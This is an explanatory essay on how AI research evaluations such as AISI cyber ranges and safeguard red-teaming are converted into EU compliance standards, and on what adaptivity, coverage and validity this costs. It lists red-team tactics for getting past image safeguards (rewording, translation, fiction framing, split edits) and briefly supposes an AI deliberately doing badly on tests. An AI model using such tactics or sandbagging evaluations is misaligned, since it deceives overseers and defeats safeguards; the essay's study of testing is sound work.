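# What is lost when research evaluations become compliance standards

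## How a research evaluation becomes a compliance standard

A research evaluation is a test that researchers build to find out what an AI model can do or how it fails, and they may change it as they learn. AI companies, universities and government institutes run these tests, mostly on the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Companies use the results to decide what protections a model needs before release, and governments use them to keep up with the technology. A compliance test, by contrast, serves to show that a firm has met a legal or contractual requirement, so different firms and assessors must be able to repeat it, and a regulator must be able to rely on the result when a firm disputes it.

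The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to test many AI products and the most powerful models, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A research evaluation that its makers could rewrite in an afternoon may therefore become a standard that a committee needs years to agree on. People disagree about what testing loses when this happens, and most of the evidence so far comes from fields other than AI.

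### A hacking test and a safeguard test

Dangerous-capability evaluations are research evaluations of abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated the most advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks that experts build with a chain of weaknesses. An attacker must exploit each weakness to reach the next. The model starts with initial access to the network and must reach the end of the chain without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

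In 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished this range in six out of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three out of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a harder range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three out of ten attempts. AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview than in its earlier reports, and noted that later versions of the same model can change its estimates even without a new release. This complicates any rule that ties a test result to a product on its launch day.

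A cyber range has no human attacker in it, so it cannot show how much a model helps a person. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial that AISI commissioned to measure this. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without, and the researchers compared how far each group got. Both tests concern AI and cyber attacks, but a model could do badly on one and still be dangerous as measured by the other.

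A safeguard test tries to get past the protections around a model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. Its preamble lists possible safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. To test such safeguards, a red team (people who play the attacker) would first ask for a forbidden image directly, then reword the request, try it in another language, present it as fiction or split it into harmless-looking edits. They would record how often an image came out and how many hours they needed to find a method that worked.

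Breaking the safeguard once proves that it can fail, but failing to break it proves much less, and how much it proves depends on who tried, for how long and with what tools.

### What a test can lose

Adaptivity is how quickly a test changes when models, threats or knowledge change. AISI's hacking tests show why this matters. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well, and that the tests were becoming too easy for the newest models. A research institute can respond by building harder tasks. But if a law had named the old ones, the loss of adaptivity would show up as near-perfect scores,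 year after year, on a test that no longer distinguished between models. One can also measure the loss directly, as the time between a known change in models or attacks and the matching change in the test.

Adversarial effort is the skill, time, access and freedom that testers put into making a system fail. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, much of this effort goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training. AISI's February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a tester with a bigger budget might have got more out of the same models. Evaluators can check for a loss of effort by having a second team, with more time or deeper access, test a system that has already passed. If that team breaks it quickly, the pass meant little. Records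 of hours, budgets and attempts also help, because a pass rate that rises while testers' hours fall may reflect weaker testing.

Coverage is the share of the ways a system can cause harm that the tests examine. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A good score therefore shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network, but not how it would fare against a bank. Coverage is probably the hardest of these properties to measure, since nobody has a full list of the ways a general-purpose model can do harm. In practice, it can be checked afterwards by counting how many actual incidents happened in a way that no required test had examined.

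### The route from law to standard

Since 1985, European product law has separated goals from technical detail. The legislator writes "essential requirements", and standards bodies work out how to meet them, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Article 9 of the AI Act is a typical essential requirement. It says that the risk remaining in a high-risk AI system after the provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable". Article 8 adds that providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a guide to the process, lists the questions this leaves open, starting with who must find the risk acceptable.

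The Commission then formally asks the European standards organisations to write standards. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are the national standards institutes. The Commission made its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in June 2025. It lists ten subjects for the standards: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

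CEN and CENELEC then draft the text in a joint committee called JTC 21. The drafters are experts from the national institutes, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. They work by consensus and under confidentiality rules. When a draft is complete, the national institutes comment on it, the drafters revise it, and the institutes vote. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may settle a disagreement by leaving out the disputed material, and the finished standard may then cover less than the Commission asked for. A standard can therefore omit a hazard because two countries could not agree on it, regardless of the evidence about its danger.

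Seven Commission officials follow the drafting in JTC 21 as observers but do not write the standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the technical content so long as the standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law. Its influence comes at the end, when it checks the finished text and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission may then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

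Citation by the Commission gives the document legal force as a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that a standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, Article 40 of the AI Act gives anyone who follows a cited standard a presumption of conformity (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). This shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authorities, who must show that the company does not meet the requirement. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement, so the company must show by other means that it meets whatever the standard leaves out.

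Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may instead interpret the law itself and defend that interpretation. But a company that can get legal protection by buying a standard and following it will usually do so, which is why the standard's content matters so much. If a test in the standard is outdated, an unsafe product can pass it, and the authority must then prove that the product is unsafe even though it passed a test the Commission approved.

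One AI standard has completed the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October through a Commission decision published in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must also put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements. In many cases the provider does this alone, by checking its own quality system and technical file. In others, the assessment is done by a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU state and usually paid by the provider. The available route can depend on whether the provider has applied the harmonised standards. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of a biometric identification system may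 do its own assessment only if it has applied them in full. General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment. The Commission's AI Office supervises them directly.

### Four forms of a test in law

Arguments about "putting an evaluation into law" often go wrong because the two sides have different legal forms in mind.

The most familiar form of compliance standard is a fixed test with a pass mark. Pouget and colleagues give the example of food, which passes if a laboratory finds that a sample's lead content is below a set number of parts per million. Non-experts can apply the rule, and two laboratories should agree on the result. Pouget and colleagues doubt that standards writers can produce many such numbers for AI, because AI products are too varied and there aren't decades of experience with them. Small samples are a further problem. Six successes in ten attempts at "The Last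 Ones" show that a model can do it, but they give only a crude measure of how often it succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence, they fit any true success rate from about 26% to 88%. Testing against a pass mark of 50% would take many more attempts, which a research team has no reason to run.

A **required process** fixes what the company must do but lets it choose the tests. EN 18286, for example, sets requirements for how a provider defines, implements and maintains a quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Most of the other AI standards will probably tend toward the same approach. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, called for clear requirements that an assessor can verify and warned that a document containing only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity.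 It also acknowledged that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every system, and said they should instead set criteria for choosing them. An assessor can confirm that a company followed such a process without learning much about how competent its testers were.

A **duty to meet the state of the art** ties the company to whatever competent people in the field currently do. The ban on non-consensual sexual images is an example. Under the 2026 amendment, safeguards are adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways. The duty becomes stricter as the field improves, without a committee having to update it. However, a company cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough, and an authority that thinks it has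 not must argue about what the state of the art was on a given date. Harmonised standards are poorly suited to this kind of duty. The European Commission repeats in its request to CEN and CENELEC that the requirements follow the generally acknowledged state of the art, but a standard can only record the state of the art as its drafters knew it.

In a **test run by the regulator**, the authority examines the model or sends experts to do so. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* summarises the Commission's draft rules for such tests. Providers would have to give timely access to a model's programming interfaces, source code and weights (the numbers produced by training). The draft also sets criteria for the independence of outside experts. A regulator can change such a test overnight without announcing it, so in theory this form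 gives up the least adaptivity. But the regulator needs people skilled enough to attack a frontier model, and whether it has them depends more on budgets and salaries than on legal drafting.

Real rules mix these forms. For instance, a process standard may require a company to run state-of-the-art tests, and the regulator may then repeat some of them.

### Where AI stands

The standards in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or as safety components in regulated products. The evaluations that worry researchers most, on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, concern general-purpose models. The JRC notes that the Commission's request leaves out the duties on those models, although the standards must still work for a high-risk product that contains one. None of the ten subjects on the Commission's list would cover a test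 like "The Last Ones".

Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", including for general-purpose models "as applicable", but the Commission has chosen to wait. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that it wanted to try out its Code of Practice first, and that companies might have no legal certainty before 2030 as a result. The Commission had still made no request by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

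The Code, a voluntary document from July 2025 for providers of general-purpose models, fills the gap. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The Commission describes the Code as a practical tool similar to a harmonised standard, but a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity, the one legal effect that makes a standard attractive. Any claim about how standardisation affects dangerous-capability evaluations in Europe is therefore a forecast, and the evidence for it has to come from related cases.

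The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers can either sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), complains that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. The standards route may also change, since the Commission proposed clearer deadlines and wider use of interim documents to show conformity in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

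The AI Office is still collecting ideas about how to test. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The open questions include which internal models and records the evaluators should see, how long they should stay, what they may publish and who should judge whether they are qualified.

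## One evaluation rewritten as a standard, step by step

Suppose a research team wants to know whether an AI model could break into a mid-sized company without human help. The team builds a simulated office network and starts the model on one employee's laptop. The model succeeds if it reads a secret string of characters in the payroll database, which is ten steps away. These steps might include finding a reused password or getting administrator rights on a server. The test and all the numbers given for it below are hypothetical.

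The research version of the test has few rules. The team builds a new network when the old one gets too easy, gives the model better hacking tools, rewords the instructions and keeps trying until the money runs out. If the model gets through the network even once, the team has learned something and writes up how it happened. But another laboratory with different tools and a smaller budget might find that the same model fails, so a committee sets out to write a version that any competent laboratory can run. Under this version, a model with more than a 50% chance of getting through will need extra protections before release.

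### Fixing the tasks and the tools

The committee first chooses one network and allows no changes to it. Two laboratories can now test a model under the same conditions, and a company can compare this year's model with last year's. But testers can no longer alter the network to investigate a surprise. If a tester notices that the model is oddly good at attacking backup servers, and the standard network has none, that observation cannot affect the result.

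A standard can fix the procedure while keeping the tasks secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a voluntary programme that gives models blind test data and scores them all with common metrics (Defense One, 2026). The programme began with image analysis, but a cyber standard could work the same way, and a trusted body could replace the network whenever it liked. Outsiders, however, could not repeat the test. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Outsiders cannot judge how hard the tests are, because the White House did not disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

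Next, the committee lists the programs the model may use, caps its computing budget and writes one set of instructions. Differences between results now reflect the models more than the skill of the testers. But attackers can use any tools they like. Suppose the model succeeds in 15% of attempts with the committee's tools, and in 30% with a better set that appears a month after the committee votes. A laboratory that follows the standard will correctly report 15%, even though attackers using the better tools will succeed 30% of the time.

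Identical instructions can also mislead more subtly, because models respond differently to the same wording. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies in nine countries and the EU. It distinguishes between scoring, which a standard should always keep the same for every model, and prompts and settings, which may need to vary depending on the purpose of the evaluation. Testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly gives little evidence of what it could do with a good one.

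### Counting the attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 15% chance per attempt, the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so the chance of succeeding at least once is about 80%.

| Hypothetical toolkit | One attempt | Ten independent attempts |
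|---|---|---|
| Committee's tools | 15% | 80% |
| Better tools | 30% | 97% |

The model meets the 50% limit if the standard allows one attempt, but not if it allows ten. With the committee's tools, the result changes from pass to fail between four attempts (48%) and five (56%). A 50% limit over ten attempts is as strict as a 6.7% limit on a single attempt. Agreeing on "50%" therefore settles very little unless the committee also agrees on the number of attempts. A member who wants a lenient rule can accept a strict-looking percentage and then argue for fewer attempts.

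The two protocols are equally easy to repeat, so repeatability is no reason to choose one over the other. The right choice depends on the attacker. An attacker targeting a particular bank may get only one attempt, if the first mistake sets off an alarm, while a criminal group with thousands of companies to choose from gets as many attempts as it can pay for.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, shows how much the counting rule matters with real models. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and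 variants. The gap was far wider for weaker models. Twelve models the researchers compared all scored at least 98.5% by the lenient count, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% by the strict count.

These questions have nothing to do with hacking. The researchers chose them because some model had already answered them or similar ones incorrectly, so the scores don't show how accurate the models are in everyday use. But if a standard required "95% correct", whether the weakest of those models passed would depend on how the standard counted repeated tries.

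For a dangerous ability, one success may be all an attacker needs, so the lenient count is the worrying one. A safeguard has to work every time. If it blocks 97% of forbidden requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty times has a 46% chance of getting at least one through.

### Scoring and the pass mark

In the invented test, a computer can check in a second whether the model has read the secret string, and two laboratories will never disagree about the result. But this pass-or-fail score hides progress. If the model has a 60% chance of clearing each of the ten steps independently, it finishes the whole chain 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step it finishes 11% of the time, and at 90% it finishes 35%. A laboratory that counts only finished attacks would probably see nothing from the first model, then a dangerous model two releases later. A research team reading the logs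 would have seen the models getting better at the individual steps before then.

A simple score can also be wrong in the other direction. The model might find the string in a file that the builders forgot to delete, and the computer would count that as a successful attack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists shortcuts of this kind and recommends that evaluators read transcripts, especially odd ones. It also warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators to test what a machine can score rather than what they wanted to know. A standards committee is under even more pressure to do this, because it needs a score that will hold up in a dispute.

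The pass mark lets the regulator hold all companies to the same threshold, but it also changes what a successful break-in means. The research team saw a single break-in as a discovery worth a month's work, while a laboratory under a 50% limit can record it and take no further action.

Writing down a pass mark also doesn't make the verdict repeatable. Suppose the committee wants a cheap test and passes any model that gets through at most once in ten attempts. A model with a true 15% chance of getting through on each attempt will pass about 54% of the time, so two laboratories that follow the standard exactly would disagree about it roughly half the time.

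More attempts would help. Fifteen successes in a hundred attempts are consistent with a true success rate of roughly 9% to 23%, at 95% confidence. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is between about 62% and 93%, which is above the 50% limit. But this requires ten times as many runs, and that money could have paid someone to look for new ways in.

### The tester's freedom

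The last step is to standardize what the tester does. On the third attempt, the model stops because it misclassifies a slow server as a dead one. A research tester would add a line telling it to wait thirty seconds, and the model might then complete the remaining steps. Under the standard, the tester records a failure and starts the fourth attempt. If the committee allowed such changes, the result would depend on who ran the test.

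Most of the earlier losses come from the values a committee chooses, or from those values becoming outdated. The committee could require the best available tools and a hundred attempts, and laboratories could still repeat the test. Freedom to search is different because a good tester is valuable for trying things that nobody wrote down, so no text can make two testers search alike.

Other laboratories can, however, repeat any attack she finds. Once she knows that the model only needs to wait thirty seconds, they can run that exact attack and confirm the result. A standard could therefore let her search however she chooses but require her to record every success in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. If she finds nothing, though, a second laboratory can confirm only that she looked.

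The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a compromise from machine learning. Evaluators split the test tasks into separate sets. They explore by hand on a few tasks, typically two to five, and use perhaps 70% to 80% of the tasks to improve their prompts and settings. They then freeze everything and report results only on the remaining 20% to 30%, which they have not seen. This gives evaluators freedom while they prepare and lets another laboratory repeat the final measurement. However, the method requires many tasks, so a committee that could agree on only one network cannot use it.

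Google launched Humanity's First Exam, a fixed test, together with a three-week public competition that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A regulator could do something similar, using a fixed test to decide whether a model passes and paying people to find harder tasks for the next version. It would still have to decide what happens to a model that passes the test and then fails one of the new tasks.

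### When attempts depend on one another

The 80% figure assumes that the ten attempts are independent and that each has a 15% chance of success. Suppose instead that the laboratory generates many versions of the network, and that 15% of them use a password system the model always beats, while it always fails on the rest. Its average success rate is still 15%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts on the same version is also only 15%. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A model that takes notes on each failure and tries something new next time could do better than 80%.

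*ISA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of programming tasks for different processor designs. In one group of 36 tasks, the model Qwen2.5-Coder solved an average of 5.3 on the first attempt, or about 15%. If every task had had that chance of success on every attempt, the model would have solved about 20 tasks within five attempts, but it solved only 7. Presumably it had a high chance of solving a few tasks and almost no chance of solving the rest. A second model, Gemma-4, solved an average of 17.7 tasks on the first attempt and 32 within five, close to the 35 or so that the same calculation predicts.

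So the same formula was nearly right for one model and off by a factor of almost three for the other. A standard that requires a ten-attempt result should make laboratories run ten attempts on the same task, rather than run one and apply the formula. Running all ten is more expensive, so a committee under pressure to keep costs down may prefer the formula.

### The routes that nobody tests

So far the test covers one way of doing harm. Suppose experts list twelve ways a model could contribute to a serious cyber attack. Breaking into an office network is one, and others might be tricking staff into giving up passwords or finding unknown flaws in popular software. The committee manages to agree on tests for four of them, and the model passes all four.

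Suppose also that each of the eight untested routes has an independent 5% chance of being open, meaning that the model could do serious harm that way. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. A model that passed all four required tests would therefore still have about a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, even if the tests were always accurate. Adding a fifth test would lower this only to about 30%. To get it below 10%, the committee would have to agree on tests for ten of the twelve routes.

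The chance that at least one of the eight untested routes is open also depends on whether the routes are independent. If a single underlying ability, such as very good programming, opens either all eight or none, the chance is only 5%, but then all eight are open at once. If no two routes can be open together, the chance is 40%. The average number of open routes is 0.4 in every case. The shared-ability case is in one way the easiest for a regulator, because the same ability would probably also show up on the four routes that the laboratory does test. A short list of tests is most misleading when the routes are unrelated. If companies fix only what the standard tests, 5% may also be too low an estimate for each untested route.

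The number twelve is the weakest part of this calculation. If the experts had missed three further routes, each with the same 5% chance, the correct result would be 43% rather than 34%, and nobody would know. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

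A research team with money for only four tests has the same gaps in coverage on any given day, but it can choose a different four next month. A standard could recover some of this variety by having the laboratory draw four routes at random for each model. Two companies would then face different tests, and a company that failed would object to the difference.

### Three kinds of scientific quality

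The invented standard gives stable results about a narrow question. Scientists have separate names for the qualities involved, and Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI testing in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and the think tank Interface. (GPAI is general-purpose AI.)

Internal validity is how far a result is true of the test setting itself. If the invented test shows a 15% success rate only because a faulty server crashed half the runs, the result lacks internal validity. External validity is how well the result predicts what happens elsewhere, for example when criminals attack a real company. Reproducibility means that someone using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Paskov and colleagues add portability, which is how easily different institutions can run the test on their own systems.

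A single-attempt test with an old toolkit can be reproducible and internally valid. Laboratories that run it often enough will all find 15%, which is the correct result for those conditions. The test is externally invalid if attackers have better tools and try ten times.

Reproducibility is the easiest property for a standard to protect because an assessor can check it without knowing much about hacking. Paskov and colleagues suggest that evaluators securely release their code and data and document their methods and computing environment. The assessor can then confirm that the files are there and rerun the test. An assessor can also check some of their proposals for internal validity without that expertise, including rules on sample size and statistical power, and evidence that the test questions did not leak into the model's training data.

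For external validity they propose a clear definition of the risk, input from experts in the field, and strong elicitation, which may include retraining the model. An assessor has to judge whether the experts were good and the elicitation strong. Rerunning the test won't settle either question, and although a real attack would, that evidence comes too late. If a committee leaves out whatever it cannot agree on, it will probably drop external validity first. The EU's Code of Practice does require model evaluations to have all three qualities, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, but it is unclear whether an authority can enforce a duty of strong elicitation.

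In 2024, when the EU was still working out its rules for general-purpose models, Paskov and colleagues warned that standards could be harmful if they did not adapt. They proposed a taskforce of vetted, independent researchers inside the bodies the AI Act had created, to keep the standards current. If it worked fast enough, the taskforce would fix the outdated toolkit, but external validity still would not be something an assessor could check off, and companies would face requirements that could change from one model to the next.

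Developers list the ways a model could do harm, design stand-in tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can't, it passes the evaluation, and they conclude that it is safe to release. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that this conclusion rests on assumptions that developers seldom state. Developers assume that their list of threats is complete, that a model that fails a stand-in task can't do the real thing either, and that the testers got the model to show its full ability.

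In the invented case, these assumptions are that there are only twelve routes, that a model which cannot cross the simulated network cannot cross a real one, and that the committee's toolkit was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart thought such assumptions might be defensible when the worry is a criminal using the model, since evaluators can try to know as much as the criminal does. They did not see how to defend them when the worry is an AI system acting for itself, because it might find routes that no human has thought of or deliberately do badly on the test.

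Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulation to make developers publish their assumptions, where publication is safe, and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if the experts found the justification inadequate. Requiring developers to publish and justify their assumptions seems right. A company that had tested four routes would have to write down why it believed the other eight were closed, and the gap would still be visible after the company passed. But two experts may well disagree about whether a justification is adequate, so the review would reopen the dispute that the committee had removed from the test. The stopping rule is also very severe, given that Barnett and Thiergart thought many of the assumptions could not yet be justified. A regulator with that rule would probably accept thin justifications or never apply it.

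### What NIST fixes and what it leaves open

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft called AI 800-2, the most official attempt so far to write down good practice for one kind of evaluation. It is about automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its own guide on this draft.

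The draft gives its firmest guidance on what evaluators should disclose. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, they should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, report the uncertainty around a score, and avoid claims the benchmark doesn't support. The draft leaves much of the protocol to their judgement. For instance, they choose the number of trials per task by weighing cost against uncertainty, and when the stakes are high they may look at best-case or worst-case behaviour instead of the average.

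A laboratory could follow all this advice and run the invented test with either one attempt or ten, as long as it reported which. A careful reader could then work out what the result meant. The advice is sensible for researchers, because they have different questions. A regulator turning it into a compliance test would have to settle the choices it leaves open, including the number of attempts, which decided the verdict on the invented model.

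In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement rather than an option. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. They also pointed out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, which a single run cannot reveal. One may always fail the same tasks, which its users can then avoid, while the other fails different tasks each time. The request is modest, since repeated runs would cost some money but would not restrict evaluators' freedom to search.

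In a companion report, AI 800-3, introduced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST tested its statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks. For the invented test, the first kind of accuracy is how often a model gets through one frozen network, and the second is how often it gets through networks of that type. A committee that writes "success rate" into a standard needs to say which it means.

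Automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, as Smith reports from the NIST draft. Attacks on computer networks don't stay that way for long. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves out the evaluations that depend most on a skilled tester's freedom: red-teaming, agents that carry out long tasks with tools, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a human. It does note that many of its practices also apply to agents. NIST issued a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February.

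## Three views on what the law should fix

Suppose the company behind the model in the invented network test wants to release it. The law could specify the network, the tools, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and allow the release if the model passes. It could instead require the company to test competently, using whatever methods are needed, and to act on the results. Or it could provide for outside investigators who attack the model however they like and replace their tests when those stop being informative.

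All of these approaches have serious defenders. Few defenders want only one method, so they disagree mainly about which parts of the arrangement the law should fix and which parts people should be free to change.

### Fix the test

A company that knows the pass mark in advance can run the test months before release and still have time to add protections. If the test is part of a harmonised standard, the company also benefits from a presumption of conformity. Under a general duty to test well, a company may find out only in court whether it did enough. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want regulators to start with broad principles, but even they concede in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce.

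A common test also treats companies alike. If companies design their own tests, a careless company can pick an easy network and report a better result than a careful rival with a safer model. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that without standard procedures and protection against gaming, companies can manipulate results, and nobody can compare one provider's models with another's.

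Another problem for the law to fix is that a company may not want to act on a bad result. Leicht described this in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, when OpenAI's o1 was new. Developers were publishing worrying evaluation results and releasing the models anyway, and evaluators seldom said whether a release should go ahead. Leicht feared that this would teach everyone to ignore evaluations. If o1 did no great harm, opponents of regulation could point out that evaluators had worried about o1 too. A binding pass mark would end this habit, because a failed test would hold up the release whatever the company thought of the result. Leicht's milder proposal was that each evaluation include a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits.

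A fixed test also suits a small regulator, because a few technical staff can rerun a published test and compare the result with the limit. Judging whether a company's red team was ingenious enough takes much rarer skills.

Vanschoren's study shows how standard tests could have legal force without deciding on their own whether a model may be sold. The Joint Research Centre published it as an external study, so it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The study is about which general-purpose models should be classed as having systemic risk, which brings heavier duties under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this classification if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Vanschoren would instead look at how capable the model is and how it does on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. A model that is only average at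 general reasoning may still be willing and able to help with a cyber attack, and a capability score would not show this.

To keep costs down, Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would take a cheap set of capability tests, with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that stayed below a threshold and showed no warning signs would usually need no further testing, unless its maker intended it for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis. The others would take harder tests for particular dangers, including help with biological weapons. A group of experts would set the threshold and retire old benchmarks, and the authorities would update the tests about every six months, so each test would be fixed only for a short time. Vanschoren also considers human red-teaming indispensable and doubts that a single score can describe a model's risks.

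The usual complaint against detailed rules is their cost, especially for small companies. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, expect future AI systems to do much of the compliance work, including running safety evaluations, writing the reports, watching for incidents and answering the regulator's letters. The two disagree about how much to regulate AI in general, but both see a use for automated compliance. If it made compliance cheaper, a regulator could require more safety at the same cost, or the same safety at a lower cost.

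They propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until software can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and make engineering a pathogen much easier for someone without advanced training than it would be with the internet alone. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable testing tool existed. The tool would have to be available to every affected firm for at most $10,000 per evaluation, wrongly flag at most 1% of the models outside the law and miss at most 1% of those inside it. It would also have to summarise its analysis for a busy human reviewer. If 1% of models fell under the law, a tool with exactly those error rates would be wrong about half the models it flagged.

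Firms that used an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections, or a court might presume that they had complied unless the regulator proved otherwise. This is close to what a harmonised standard offers. O'Keefe and Frazier write about when to regulate and don't argue directly for fixed tests, but their argument suits fixed tests best, because software can certify compliance cheaply only if someone has written down what compliance means. They accept that some red-teaming needs people, that no software can shorten a compulsory waiting period, and that a trigger could bring a law into force too late if the dangerous ability arrives before the tool that detects it.

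### Fix the duty

A fixed test can work well for car safety but might not for AI. A car that survives a crash at 100 km/h should also survive one at 60, because engineers know how speed and construction affect the outcome. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points out that nobody has a comparable theory of AI models. If a model fails to cross one simulated network, no known principle predicts what it will do on the next one, so passing the safety test may give false assurance. People who accept this argument tend to want the law to fix what the company is responsible for and leave the test open.

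*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) sets out three approaches that specialists in regulation distinguish. Prescriptive regulation tells a company what to do. It might require a chemical plant to fit a particular filter, for example. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as an emissions limit, and lets the company decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires the company to identify the risks its business creates and plan how to manage them, with penalties if it has no plan or doesn't follow it. Under this approach, the chemical plant would have to find out what could leak and show how it will prevent this.

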